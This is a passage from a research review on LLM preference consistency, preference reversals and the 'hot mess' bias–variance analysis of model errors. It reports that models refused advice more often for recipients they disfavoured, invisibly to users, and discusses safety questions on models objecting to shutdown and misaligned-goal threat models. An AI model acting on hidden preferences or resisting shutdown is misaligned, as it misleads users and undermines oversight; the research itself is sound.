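| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At the highest setting, the total fell by 17.7 percentage points but the minimum fell by only 7.1. Much of the improvement therefore came from less variable answers, and choices and prices moved only somewhat closer together. The models' choices and prices rarely disagreed on eight extra pairs in which one gamble was better outright, which suggests that the models could compare gambles well enough.

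The way ties are counted may exaggerate the problem. Suppose a model prices both gambles at their average value of $9 and then always takes the safer one. Those answers don't contradict each other, but c is 100% and v is 50%, so the disagreement rate is 50%, all of it in the classic direction. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal average values, and a model that calculates averages would produce such ties on those pairs.

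The experiment tested one model from each of four companies. All four were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, with the biggest improvement in Claude and the smallest in GPT-5.5. These results can't show whether larger models reverse their preferences less often, because a higher reasoning setting doesn't make a model larger and the experiment didn't compare different-sized models from the same company.

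### Two ways of asking for a price

Contradictions also appear when the questions don't involve gambles. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user's tastes to six models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers are therefore predictions of that user's preferences, not the models' own.

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another. If the rooms cost $150 and $190, the first leaves the user $50 better off and the second $70. The researchers also asked the model directly how much the second price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive. To match its own estimates, the model should answer that the price would have to rise by $20.

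The direct answer differed significantly from the calculated one in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these differences were in the amount. The two methods showed a clear preference for opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons.

Qwen 3.6 27B, the smallest of the three open models, had the fewest significant differences but the largest error when Ford and colleagues fitted one set of values to all of a model's answers about hotels. Its error was 45% of the average price, compared with 19% to 20% for the three proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Noisy answers would explain both of Qwen's results, since they are hard to fit and also make real differences hard to detect, so its few significant differences may not mean that small models are more consistent. The proprietary models also had smaller errors than the open ones on apartments,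 but not on flights. These results are only weak evidence that the gap shrinks with capability.

### Letting a model answer "equal" or "it depends"

The preferences a model states can also differ from the ones its decisions imply. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two conflicting values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which the model is monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other.

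In some versions, the models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended. They gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the stated-preference questions, depending on the model, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference every time.

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which changed how closely the stated and revealed rankings matched. The last column of the table shows how that match varied with capability in the 16 models with a score on a general capability index. A positive number means the two rankings matched more closely in more capable models.

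| Neutral answers allowed | Match between stated and revealed rankings | Correlation of the match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| In neither | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
| For stated values only | Usually higher | 0.58 |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Allowing neutral answers about stated values raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When a model has no preference between two values, the order of the options can decide a forced choice and add noise to the ranking. Removing the neutral answers leaves only the comparisons in which the model chooses one value over the other.

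In the dilemmas, the same step can leave too few answers to rank the values reliably. If a model answers "it depends" in 95% of them, only 150 dilemmas remain for ordering 16 values. A correlation near zero may then reflect a poorly measured revealed ranking, so it doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values. "It depends" can also be a sensible answer to the abstract question. Someone might refuse to rank privacy against truthfulness in general but decide firmly once they know the details of a case.

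The gap shrank with capability in only one of the three versions. That trend is tentative, because its p-value of 0.02 narrowly misses the usual threshold after correcting for three tests. Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and telling the model to follow it strictly. This often widened the gap, including in all the Claude models.

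### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* compares three ways of asking about the same 5,144 situations, using 35 configurations of open models. The model rates how closely a response matches its own thoughts, chooses between two responses, or writes its own answer. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network, but chose a different response when comparing responses in pairs. Its own answer recommended consulting a divorce lawyer.

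Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. The median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. Tied ratings count as half, so this figure understates the agreement in models that often give two responses the same rating. A model that tied a third of the pairs and always chose the higher-rated response in the rest would score only 83%.

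The researchers also used other models to infer how strongly each set of answers expressed ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation between the value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.50 for choices and free answers. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the main scoring method detected no value in nearly half of the free answers. The results of Mazeika and colleagues' free-form test, which had no such scoring step, also only partly matched forced choices.

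When models later had to choose between their own free answer and one of the supplied responses, all 17 configurations with enough data for this test strongly favoured their own. This could reflect stable values or a preference for their own writing style.

Model size had no clear effect on how often ratings and choices agreed. Agreement was highest in Qwen3.6 27B (86%) and Qwen3.6 35B (84%), which are among the largest models in the study. But Gemma 4 26B, nearly as large, reached only 70%, and agreement was slightly higher in Qwen2.5 7B than in Qwen2.5 14B.

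A much smaller experiment changed only the format of the reply. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 12, which included doing nothing and doing anything they liked. They ranked the same tasks above and below doing nothing whether they replied in free text or in a fixed format. The strength of these preferences often differed between formats, partly because the models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply in free text.

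The experiment also offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating was roughly the sum of its two tasks' ratings. However, Haiku preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, but preferred doing nothing to sequences of those tasks. This isn't necessarily incoherent, since a person might be glad to do one chore but not two. The experiment tested only two small models, so it can't show whether any of this changes with size.

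### Do preferences predict what a model does?

The comparisons so far all compare one answer with another. Even the revealed preferences in the dilemmas come from imaginary situations, and Wang and colleagues argue that such choices don't reveal preferences because they have no consequences. They had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. When the models could do a short or a long version of the same job, they picked the short one more often if the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

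The same models were also given free time to write whatever they liked, and most of their essays were contemplative. Their later forced choices matched this behaviour, with nearly every model preferring questions designed to elicit contemplative writing over questions people had posted on Quora.

Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 for the Quora questions. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. They didn't ask the models to state preferences without doing the tasks, so the study can't show whether the gap between stated and revealed preferences changes with capability.

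Choosing a task is still close to stating a preference. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their other work. Five leading models compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs and also ranked 36 of them directly. The rankings from the paired comparisons correlated with the direct rankings at 0.91 or higher in every model. The researchers then measured the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

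| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation for a recipient | Two models did better for preferred recipients, one did worse and two showed no clear difference |
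| Longer tasks that require tools | No detected difference in any model |

The result for advice is not very surprising, because asking which recipient a user should support is much like asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also said the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences. The refusals are more informative, because nobody had asked the models to treat recipients differently. A user who got a refusal could not tell that the model's preferences had made it more likely.

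Any effect on work quality was tiny. In the model with the clearest effect on the reading questions, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The longer tasks could not have revealed such a small difference. Each model made 400 attempts at the 16 cybersecurity tasks for its five favourite recipients and 400 for its five least favourite, too few to detect a gap much below five percentage points. Slama and colleagues don't name the five models, so we can't relate their results to model size or capability.

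Writing leaves more room for effort to show. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged a model to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time.

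In three of the four sets of outcomes, the prize was lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was worth having. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the model's entry beat one written with no cause at stake only 40.5% of the time. The consequences of winning can therefore affect how well a model writes. The researchers chose the harmful causes separately from the rankings, so this result doesn't show that a large enough difference in utility would have the same effect. Within the range they tested, larger differences didn't help. They don't compare models by size, but no model showed a reliable effect from these differences, from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

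Tim, a researcher writing on the AI Alignment Forum, found that some preferences carry over to longer conversations. The study ranked 3,302 values for each model using 43,960 chat questions that each set two values against each other. The rankings predicted 88.1% of new comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. In four models with fairly predictable values, the rankings also tended to predict which of two values the model would express over several turns, although this test covered only 20 pairs.

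However, rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values generally didn't make it more willing to help, perhaps because training gives models firm rules about what to refuse. More capable models weren't consistently more predictable. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored just 62.6%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was one of the four predictable models.

### No preference, or different measurements?

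These gaps may arise because a model has no underlying preference and produces whatever answer suits the question, or because it has a preference that each method measures differently.

If a model had no underlying preferences, different methods of measuring them should agree only by chance. Agreement is much stronger than that when the donation rankings nearly coincide, or when ratings predict choices. This could happen only because similar questions call up the same familiar answer from the training data. Even then, a model that reliably gives the same answer to different questions has a preference in the "as if" sense that this research uses.

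Differences between methods can explain why some contradictions tend to go in one direction. Asking for a choice between gambles may draw attention to the odds, while asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the prize. Psychologists have offered this explanation for people. A model could be affected in the same way, could be reproducing a pattern described in its training data, or both. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's commitments from the process that turns them into answers, and notes that a new format may change either or both.

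The second explanation can too easily excuse any contradiction, because two methods that disagree can always be said to measure different things. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the stricter approach of inferring a preference from choices and then testing whether it holds elsewhere. The donation rankings pass this test for advice, but the utilities in the writing competition fail it as incentives. That doesn't make the utilities meaningless, since a human translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both.

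The evidence best fits the view that models have firm preferences about some things and none about others. Models often give neutral answers when they can, so many forced choices probably record a preference where there is hardly any. Models' stated values match their decisions better once neutral answers are removed. In Tim's conversations, preferences between two values carried over best when the values were far apart in the ranking.

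Noise makes it hard to tell whether the real gaps between methods shrink as models become more capable. If repeating one method gives rankings that correlate at r₁, and repeating the other gives rankings that correlate at r₂, the expected correlation between the two methods is at most √(r₁r₂), assuming their errors are independent. If r₁ is 0.8 and r₂ is 0.7, the limit is 0.75, so a correlation of 0.73 would mean almost perfect agreement after accounting for noise. If both were 0.95, the limit would be 0.95, and the same 0.73 would indicate a real gap. A more capable model that answers less noisily would therefore appear to have a smaller gap between methods even if its underlying preferences matched no better.

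## Do more capable models fail more randomly?

More capable models don't consistently fail more randomly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions a larger share of the remaining errors tended to vary from run to run. That share can rise even while a model's answers become more predictable. Most of the tests had right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

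### The hot mess hypothesis

The idea comes from an earlier essay by one of the same researchers, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). Sohl-Dickstein hypothesised that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal relentlessly, which would make even a slightly wrong goal disastrous.

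He tested it on 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

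These coherence rankings are opinions, and the people who gave them may not have been judging the same thing. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. They were asked how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat scores well on the first criterion because it does only one thing, while a person with a job, a family and a garden scores badly even if the three don't conflict. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the related concern that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so, because people understand fewer of its actions.

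Commenters pointed out that the choice of organisations could also create the pattern. People list organisations they have heard of, and an organisation that is neither clever nor well coordinated rarely becomes famous. Among famous organisations, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be better coordinated, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

A less coherent agent can also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has 30. He calls the survey a pilot experiment and proposes replacing the opinions with objective measurements.

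### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures whether a model makes the same mistake each time or different ones. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks different answers on different runs has high variance. Hägele and colleagues split the error into these two parts and define error incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

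error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The score is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error comes from variation between runs. For a set of questions, the score is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

A share can rise while the thing itself shrinks, as two invented models illustrate:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
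|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The large model has a quarter of the small model's error and half the variance, but twice the error incoherence, because bias fell faster than variance.

On a single task, a higher success rate can by itself raise error incoherence. The coding part of the study uses unit tests, automatic checks that a program either passes or fails. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Error incoherence is the variance divided by this total, so on one unit test it equals p, the pass rate.

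| Runs that pass (of 30) | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A model that passes 3 of 30 attempts is exactly as predictable as one that passes 27, even though their pass rates are 10% and 90%.

The score for a set of tests is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often. It can therefore fall as a model improves, if the only tests the model still fails are ones it fails every time. For example, if a model goes from passing each of ten tests 80% of the time to always passing nine and always failing the tenth, its score falls from 0.8 to 0.

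For multiple-choice questions, the main charts use a logarithmic version of the measure, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares each run's probabilities with a geometric average across all runs, which puts most of the weight on the most common answer. When a model replies with a single letter and the right letter is its most common reply, this version counts nearly all of its error on that question as variance. Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with the other versions they tried.

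### Longer reasoning goes with more varied errors

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the MMLU exam, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives.

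Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the two exams, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set, so the variance on those exams combines sampling noise with the effect of changing the examples.

They then sorted the questions by how much a model wrote before answering. Error incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model and, on the software problems, with the number of actions. In the Qwen3 family, the level of error incoherence on GPQA and its rise with reasoning length were nearly identical at every model size, although the larger models got more questions right. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

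Difficulty is an alternative explanation, because models write more on hard questions and get fewer of them right. To control for it, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning.

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the questions themselves could still produce this result. Suppose the obvious method leads to answer B in five lines, while any plausible route to A, C or D takes a page. Short reasoning will then nearly always end in B, and long reasoning will end in more varied answers, whichever model is answering. A model could also reason for longer in the runs where it is already unsure. So reasoning length can help predict which answers will vary, but the experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning makes them vary.

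Changing the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may think, comes closer to testing cause and effect. A larger budget slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone made answers more random, incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. In other tests, turning reasoning on raised most models' scores on the value ladders but usually made personality ratings in PERSIST more variable.

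Averaging several answers is a more reliable way to reduce the variation. An average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but only 1/E of the variance. For the large model in the first table, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and error incoherence from 0.50 to 0.17. The researchers confirmed the 1/E rule with o4-mini by collecting 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. Averaging helps little once an agent has taken an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

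### The effect of model size

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues divided the exam questions into equal groups by difficulty, which they measured by the length of Qwen3 32B's reasoning on each question. They repeated the analysis with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

| Setting | Error incoherence as size increases |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Stays level or rises, with a noisy trend |
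| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Tends to rise |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | No upward trend |
| All three families, hardest GPQA questions | Tends to rise |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | Rises |

In Qwen3, bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group of questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. The larger models were no more variable on hard questions in absolute terms, but variance made up more of their error because bias had fallen more.

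Difficulty may matter because of how the score responds to gains in accuracy. On a hard question, a small model may nearly always fail while a larger one succeeds about half the time, which raises the score. On easy questions, a larger model may always answer correctly where a smaller one only sometimes did, leaving only a few consistent errors, which lowers the score. Accuracy improves in both cases, so part of the pattern could come from how it improves, even if capable models have no tendency to behave more erratically.

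The last row of the table comes from an artificial task. The researchers wrote a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and kept a tenth of them for validation. On the rest, they trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. They then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 starting points, and compared its end points with the true lowest point.

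As models grew larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Suppose each tenfold increase in model size halves the squared bias but cuts the variance by only a fifth. If squared bias started at 0.30 and variance at 0.10, error incoherence would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 after one increase and to 0.46 after two. If these rates continued, it would approach 1 even as total error approached zero.

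This experiment is very different from a chatbot choosing between options. The models ran at temperature 0, so the variance must come from the different starting points, not from repeating the same task. Training also gave them only one goal to learn.

### What critics objected to

The best-known criticism is *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which RobertM posted on LessWrong in February 2026. It mainly objects that readers will take the technical term "incoherent" in its everyday sense. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model almost never goes wrong, but it counts as extremely "incoherent" because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly "coherent".

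Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would still rather have the first model. If it ever pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. He agreed about the broken model. He also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall but put no meaningful effort into whether the remaining errors are consistent.

His reply depends on what the rare failures are like. A variance of 0.001 could come from thousands of harmless slips or from a few runs in which the model competently does something terrible. Error incoherence can't distinguish these cases. It compares only the final outcomes of separate runs, so it can't show whether the model followed a coherent plan in one run that it didn't follow in the next.

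The two also disagreed about the effect of size. RobertM wrote that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments, and that Gemma 3's error incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since the relationship between size and incoherence was mixed for language models but clearly positive in both the optimiser task and his 2023 survey. The optimiser task and the survey are the weakest evidence about language models, because the first uses tiny models on an artificial task and the second records the opinions of 11 people. The experiments on language models deserve the most weight, and they show no consistent trend.

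RobertM argued that the optimiser task provides almost no evidence about superintelligent AI, because its small models fail from lack of ability and not because they favour a different outcome. Sohl-Dickstein responded that trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. His reply is a reasonable case for running the experiment, but it doesn't establish that this trend continues in models with billions of parameters and many competing goals.

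### What the researchers revised

A reply on behalf of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of the paper mostly uses "error-incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy.

Hägele and colleagues are more careful in their revised post. They originally described their results as "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of untrained goals, and they now call them "a piece of evidence". In a heading, they replaced the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also explain that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals.

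The paper's abstract still presents the main conclusions, describing larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings, without the qualifier, and predicting that advanced AI is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That prediction goes well beyond the data. Few of the tasks gave a model any reason to pursue a goal of its own, so a lack of consistent misbehaviour on them is weak evidence about how models would behave when they have such a reason.

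### Repeating an agent's task

Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also provide evidence because researchers can run the same task several times. These studies don't agree on a trend either.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models are generally more robust to changes in their conditions and better at judging their own confidence, but often less consistent from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), by contrast, the most accurate model was also the most consistent. Across 8,000 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per task, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for the older Llama 3.1 70B.

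Hard tasks can produce systematic errors as well as random ones. The second study found 61 combinations of model and hard task in which the model behaved consistently, and the scoring marked 52 of them as incorrect. About 30% of those 52 were right answers worded differently, so more than half of the 61 were real failures.

The variation may also be concentrated in a few tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were run repeatedly, the score changed on 18% of them for one GPT model and 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. In a larger set of 87 tasks, the standard deviation was 0.007 for Sonnet's median task but 0.35 for the quarter of tasks that varied. An average over all the tasks would describe neither group well. Similarly, a model making forced choices can be steady on most pairs and erratic on the close ones.

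### Choices with no right answer

Error incoherence can't be applied directly to preferences, because bias is the distance from the right answer, and a choice between a library and a park has no right answer. Using the model's own average choice as the target doesn't solve this. Bias would then be zero by definition, and every model whose answers varied at all would score 1, whether it picked the library 51% of the time or 99%.

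Variance can be calculated without a target, so it could be used on its own, but it would only be another measure of decisiveness. For a library with a win rate of p, variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. Mazeika and colleagues found that decisiveness increases with capability. Their result is compatible with the hot mess findings, because a model's answers can vary less even as variance accounts for a larger share of its remaining error.

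Another option is to use a ranking fitted to the model's other choices as the target. Bias would then measure consistent departures from the ranking, and variance would measure noise around it. However, error incoherence would then reflect only sampling noise and miss structural incoherence. For example, a model that repeats the same preference cycle every time would have some bias but no variance, so its error incoherence would be 0, the most "coherent" score possible.

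The safety questions come closest to preferences, because many of them ask what the model would want. Hägele and colleagues used the answer that developers would consider aligned as the target, so a model that always gave the opposite answer would score 0. This is useful to evaluators because a model that consistently objects to being switched off presents a different problem from one that objects in half its runs. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

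They also removed the answer options from these questions and let the models reply freely. With no target to measure bias against, they converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how widely the replies to each question were spread. The spread generally increased with the length of the reasoning. Some of it could come from different wordings of the same view, and the experiment compared models from different companies instead of several sizes from one family, so it can't show whether larger models' preferences vary more.

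## How could a study settle whether instability grows with scale?

A study could settle the question by giving the same choices to models of several sizes from the same families, under enough conditions to measure each kind of instability separately. Existing studies have done only part of this. Tosato and colleagues compared sizes within families but collected ratings instead of choices. Trhlik and colleagues separated the effect of the task from the effect of wording but tested only five models. Most of the methods for a better study already exist, many in research on surveys of people.

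### Choosing the models

The study needs several model families, each with at least four sizes that the developer trained on the same data by the same method. It also needs published parameter counts, which rules out GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions. The number of models limits what the study can conclude, because more answers from the same models are evidence about only those models.

A study can also vary scale by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A checkpoint has as many parameters as the finished model but has seen less text. If instability changes between the two, the number of parameters can't be the reason. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the analysis should treat them as repeated measurements of one model.

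Distillation, post-training and reasoning mode can all change a model's choices without changing its size. The study should therefore include some small models that were trained on a larger model's outputs and some that were not. It should test each size before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and run each model with reasoning on and off, using a token limit high enough for long answers to finish.

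The way researchers access a model can also affect the results. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* gave 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.8 through a subscription command-line tool and again through the developer interface, with reasoning off both times. An index from 0 to 1 of how firmly the model committed to one side was 0.34 through the tool and 0.66 through the interface. Researchers who ran large models through a product and small ones directly could mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

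### Pairs with an obvious answer

Some pairs should have an obviously better option, such as a library that opens seven days a week and an otherwise identical one that opens two. A model that picks the two-day library has probably misread the question or answered at random. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, used this check on people choosing between gambles. Three of their 50 pairs had a clearly better gamble, and each pair appeared four times. They excluded the 11 of 166 participants who chose the better gamble fewer than ten times out of 12.

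Excluding models this way would bias a study of scale. Most of the excluded models would be small, so the small models that remained would be unusually good. Keeping all the models and correcting for the errors would be better.

Suppose a model replies at random in 20% of trials and follows its preferences in the rest. It will pick the worse option in 10% of obvious pairs. If its preferences alone would lead it to choose the library over the park 75% of the time, the random replies lower that to 70% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%). A researcher can use the error rate on obvious pairs to calculate the original 75% from the observed 70%. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar correction for surveys in which people sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer. For language models, the correction works only if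 random replies are as common on hard pairs as on obvious ones.

### Crossing the conditions

Each pair should appear in every combination of order, wording and context, with several samples of each combination. For 200 pairs, two orders, six wordings, five contexts and ten samples, each model would answer 120,000 prompts, slightly fewer than each model answered in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment on countries.

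A rewording must leave the question unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, content, answer format and level of reasoning.

A study has to sample at a temperature above 0 to reveal sampling noise, and one temperature may not be enough. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) found that raising the temperature inflated the scores given by a small model more than those given by a large one. A gap between model sizes at one temperature could therefore shrink or disappear at another.

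Win rates are a better summary than flip rates because a flip rate, the share of prompts on which a model gives more than one answer, rises with the number of runs. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will flip on 23% of prompts after five runs and on 64% after 20. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports flip rates from five runs of 876 harmful requests at each of four temperatures, on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models switched between refusing, partly complying and complying on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

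### Splitting the variance of a choice

The win rates make it possible to separate sampling noise from context dependence. If the library counts as 1 and the park as 0, the variance of a model's choices is p(1 − p), where p is the library's win rate. Across several equally common contexts,

total variance = average of p(1 − p) within contexts + variance of p between contexts

Two invented models show the difference:

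| | Picks the library in context 1 | Picks the library in context 2 | Variance within contexts | Variance between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Context-dependent model | 100% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

For the noisy model, p(1 − p) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both contexts, and the variance between contexts is 0 because p is the same in each. For the other model, p(1 − p) is 0 in the first context and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the second, an average of 0.08. Its win rates, 1 and 0.2, are each 0.4 from their average of 0.6, so the variance between contexts is 0.4² = 0.16.

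Both models pick the library 60% of the time overall and have a total variance of 0.24, so a study that pooled the contexts could not tell them apart. Doubling the within-context variance gives the chance that two replies to the same prompt differ, which is 48% for the noisy model and 16% for the context-dependent one.

Chance variation in estimated win rates can look like context dependence. With 20 trials per context, the noisy model's two estimates would differ by about 12 percentage points on average, even though its true win rates are the same. Unless the analysis subtracts this expected difference, small models, which tend to be noisier, will seem more dependent on context than they are.

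If the analysis leaves out a condition, it also attributes the variance from that condition to the wrong source. For a model that always replies "A", pooling the two option orders gives a within-context variance of 0.25, which looks like pure noise. Analyzing the orders separately shows that the noise is 0 and that the entire 0.25 is variance between orders.

### Adding order and wording

A mixed-effects model can separate all these influences at once. It is a regression that estimates some effects as single numbers and others as a spread across many cases. For one pair of options, a simple version is

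ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b + w + c

where the left side is the log-odds of picking the library. The terms on the right are:

- a, the model's preference between the two options, averaged over all conditions
- b, its position bias, which is positive when the library comes first and equally negative when it comes second
- w, the shift for this pair under a particular wording
- c, the shift for this pair in a particular context

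If a is 1, b is 0.5, and w and c are both 0, the library wins 82% of trials when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. In another context, where c is −2, those figures fall to 38% and 18%. Across all pairs, the standard deviation of w measures sensitivity to wording, and that of c measures context dependence. A fuller version would let the position bias vary between pairs and contexts, since Yin and colleagues found that it reversed between good and poor résumés.

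Comparing log-odds across models can mislead, because lower noise makes every term larger. If one model had half the noise of another but the same preferences, its a, b, w and c would be about twice as large. A study should therefore divide the standard deviation of c by that of a, to measure the size of the context shifts relative to the spread of the model's preferences.

This ratio and the variance split can give different results. In the earlier example of a task that reverses a slight preference, the variance between contexts is 0.12 for the decisive model (84% to 16%) but only 0.002 for the noisy one (54% to 46%), although the underlying change is the same. A study of scale should report both, because the variance shows how much a user's answers will change and the ratio shows how far the context rearranges the model's preferences.

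### What reliability theory adds

Test-retest reliability measures how closely the results agree when the same test is given twice. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, set out three conditions for interpreting it: nothing relevant changes between the tests, respondents don't remember the first test, and the people who drop out are as stable as those who stay.

A language model meets the second condition if each question starts a new conversation. It can fail the first if the company updates the model between tests, so researchers should record the exact version. Refusals and unreadable answers are equivalent to dropouts. If small models produce more of them, mostly on questions where their answers vary, discarding them will make small models look more stable than they are.

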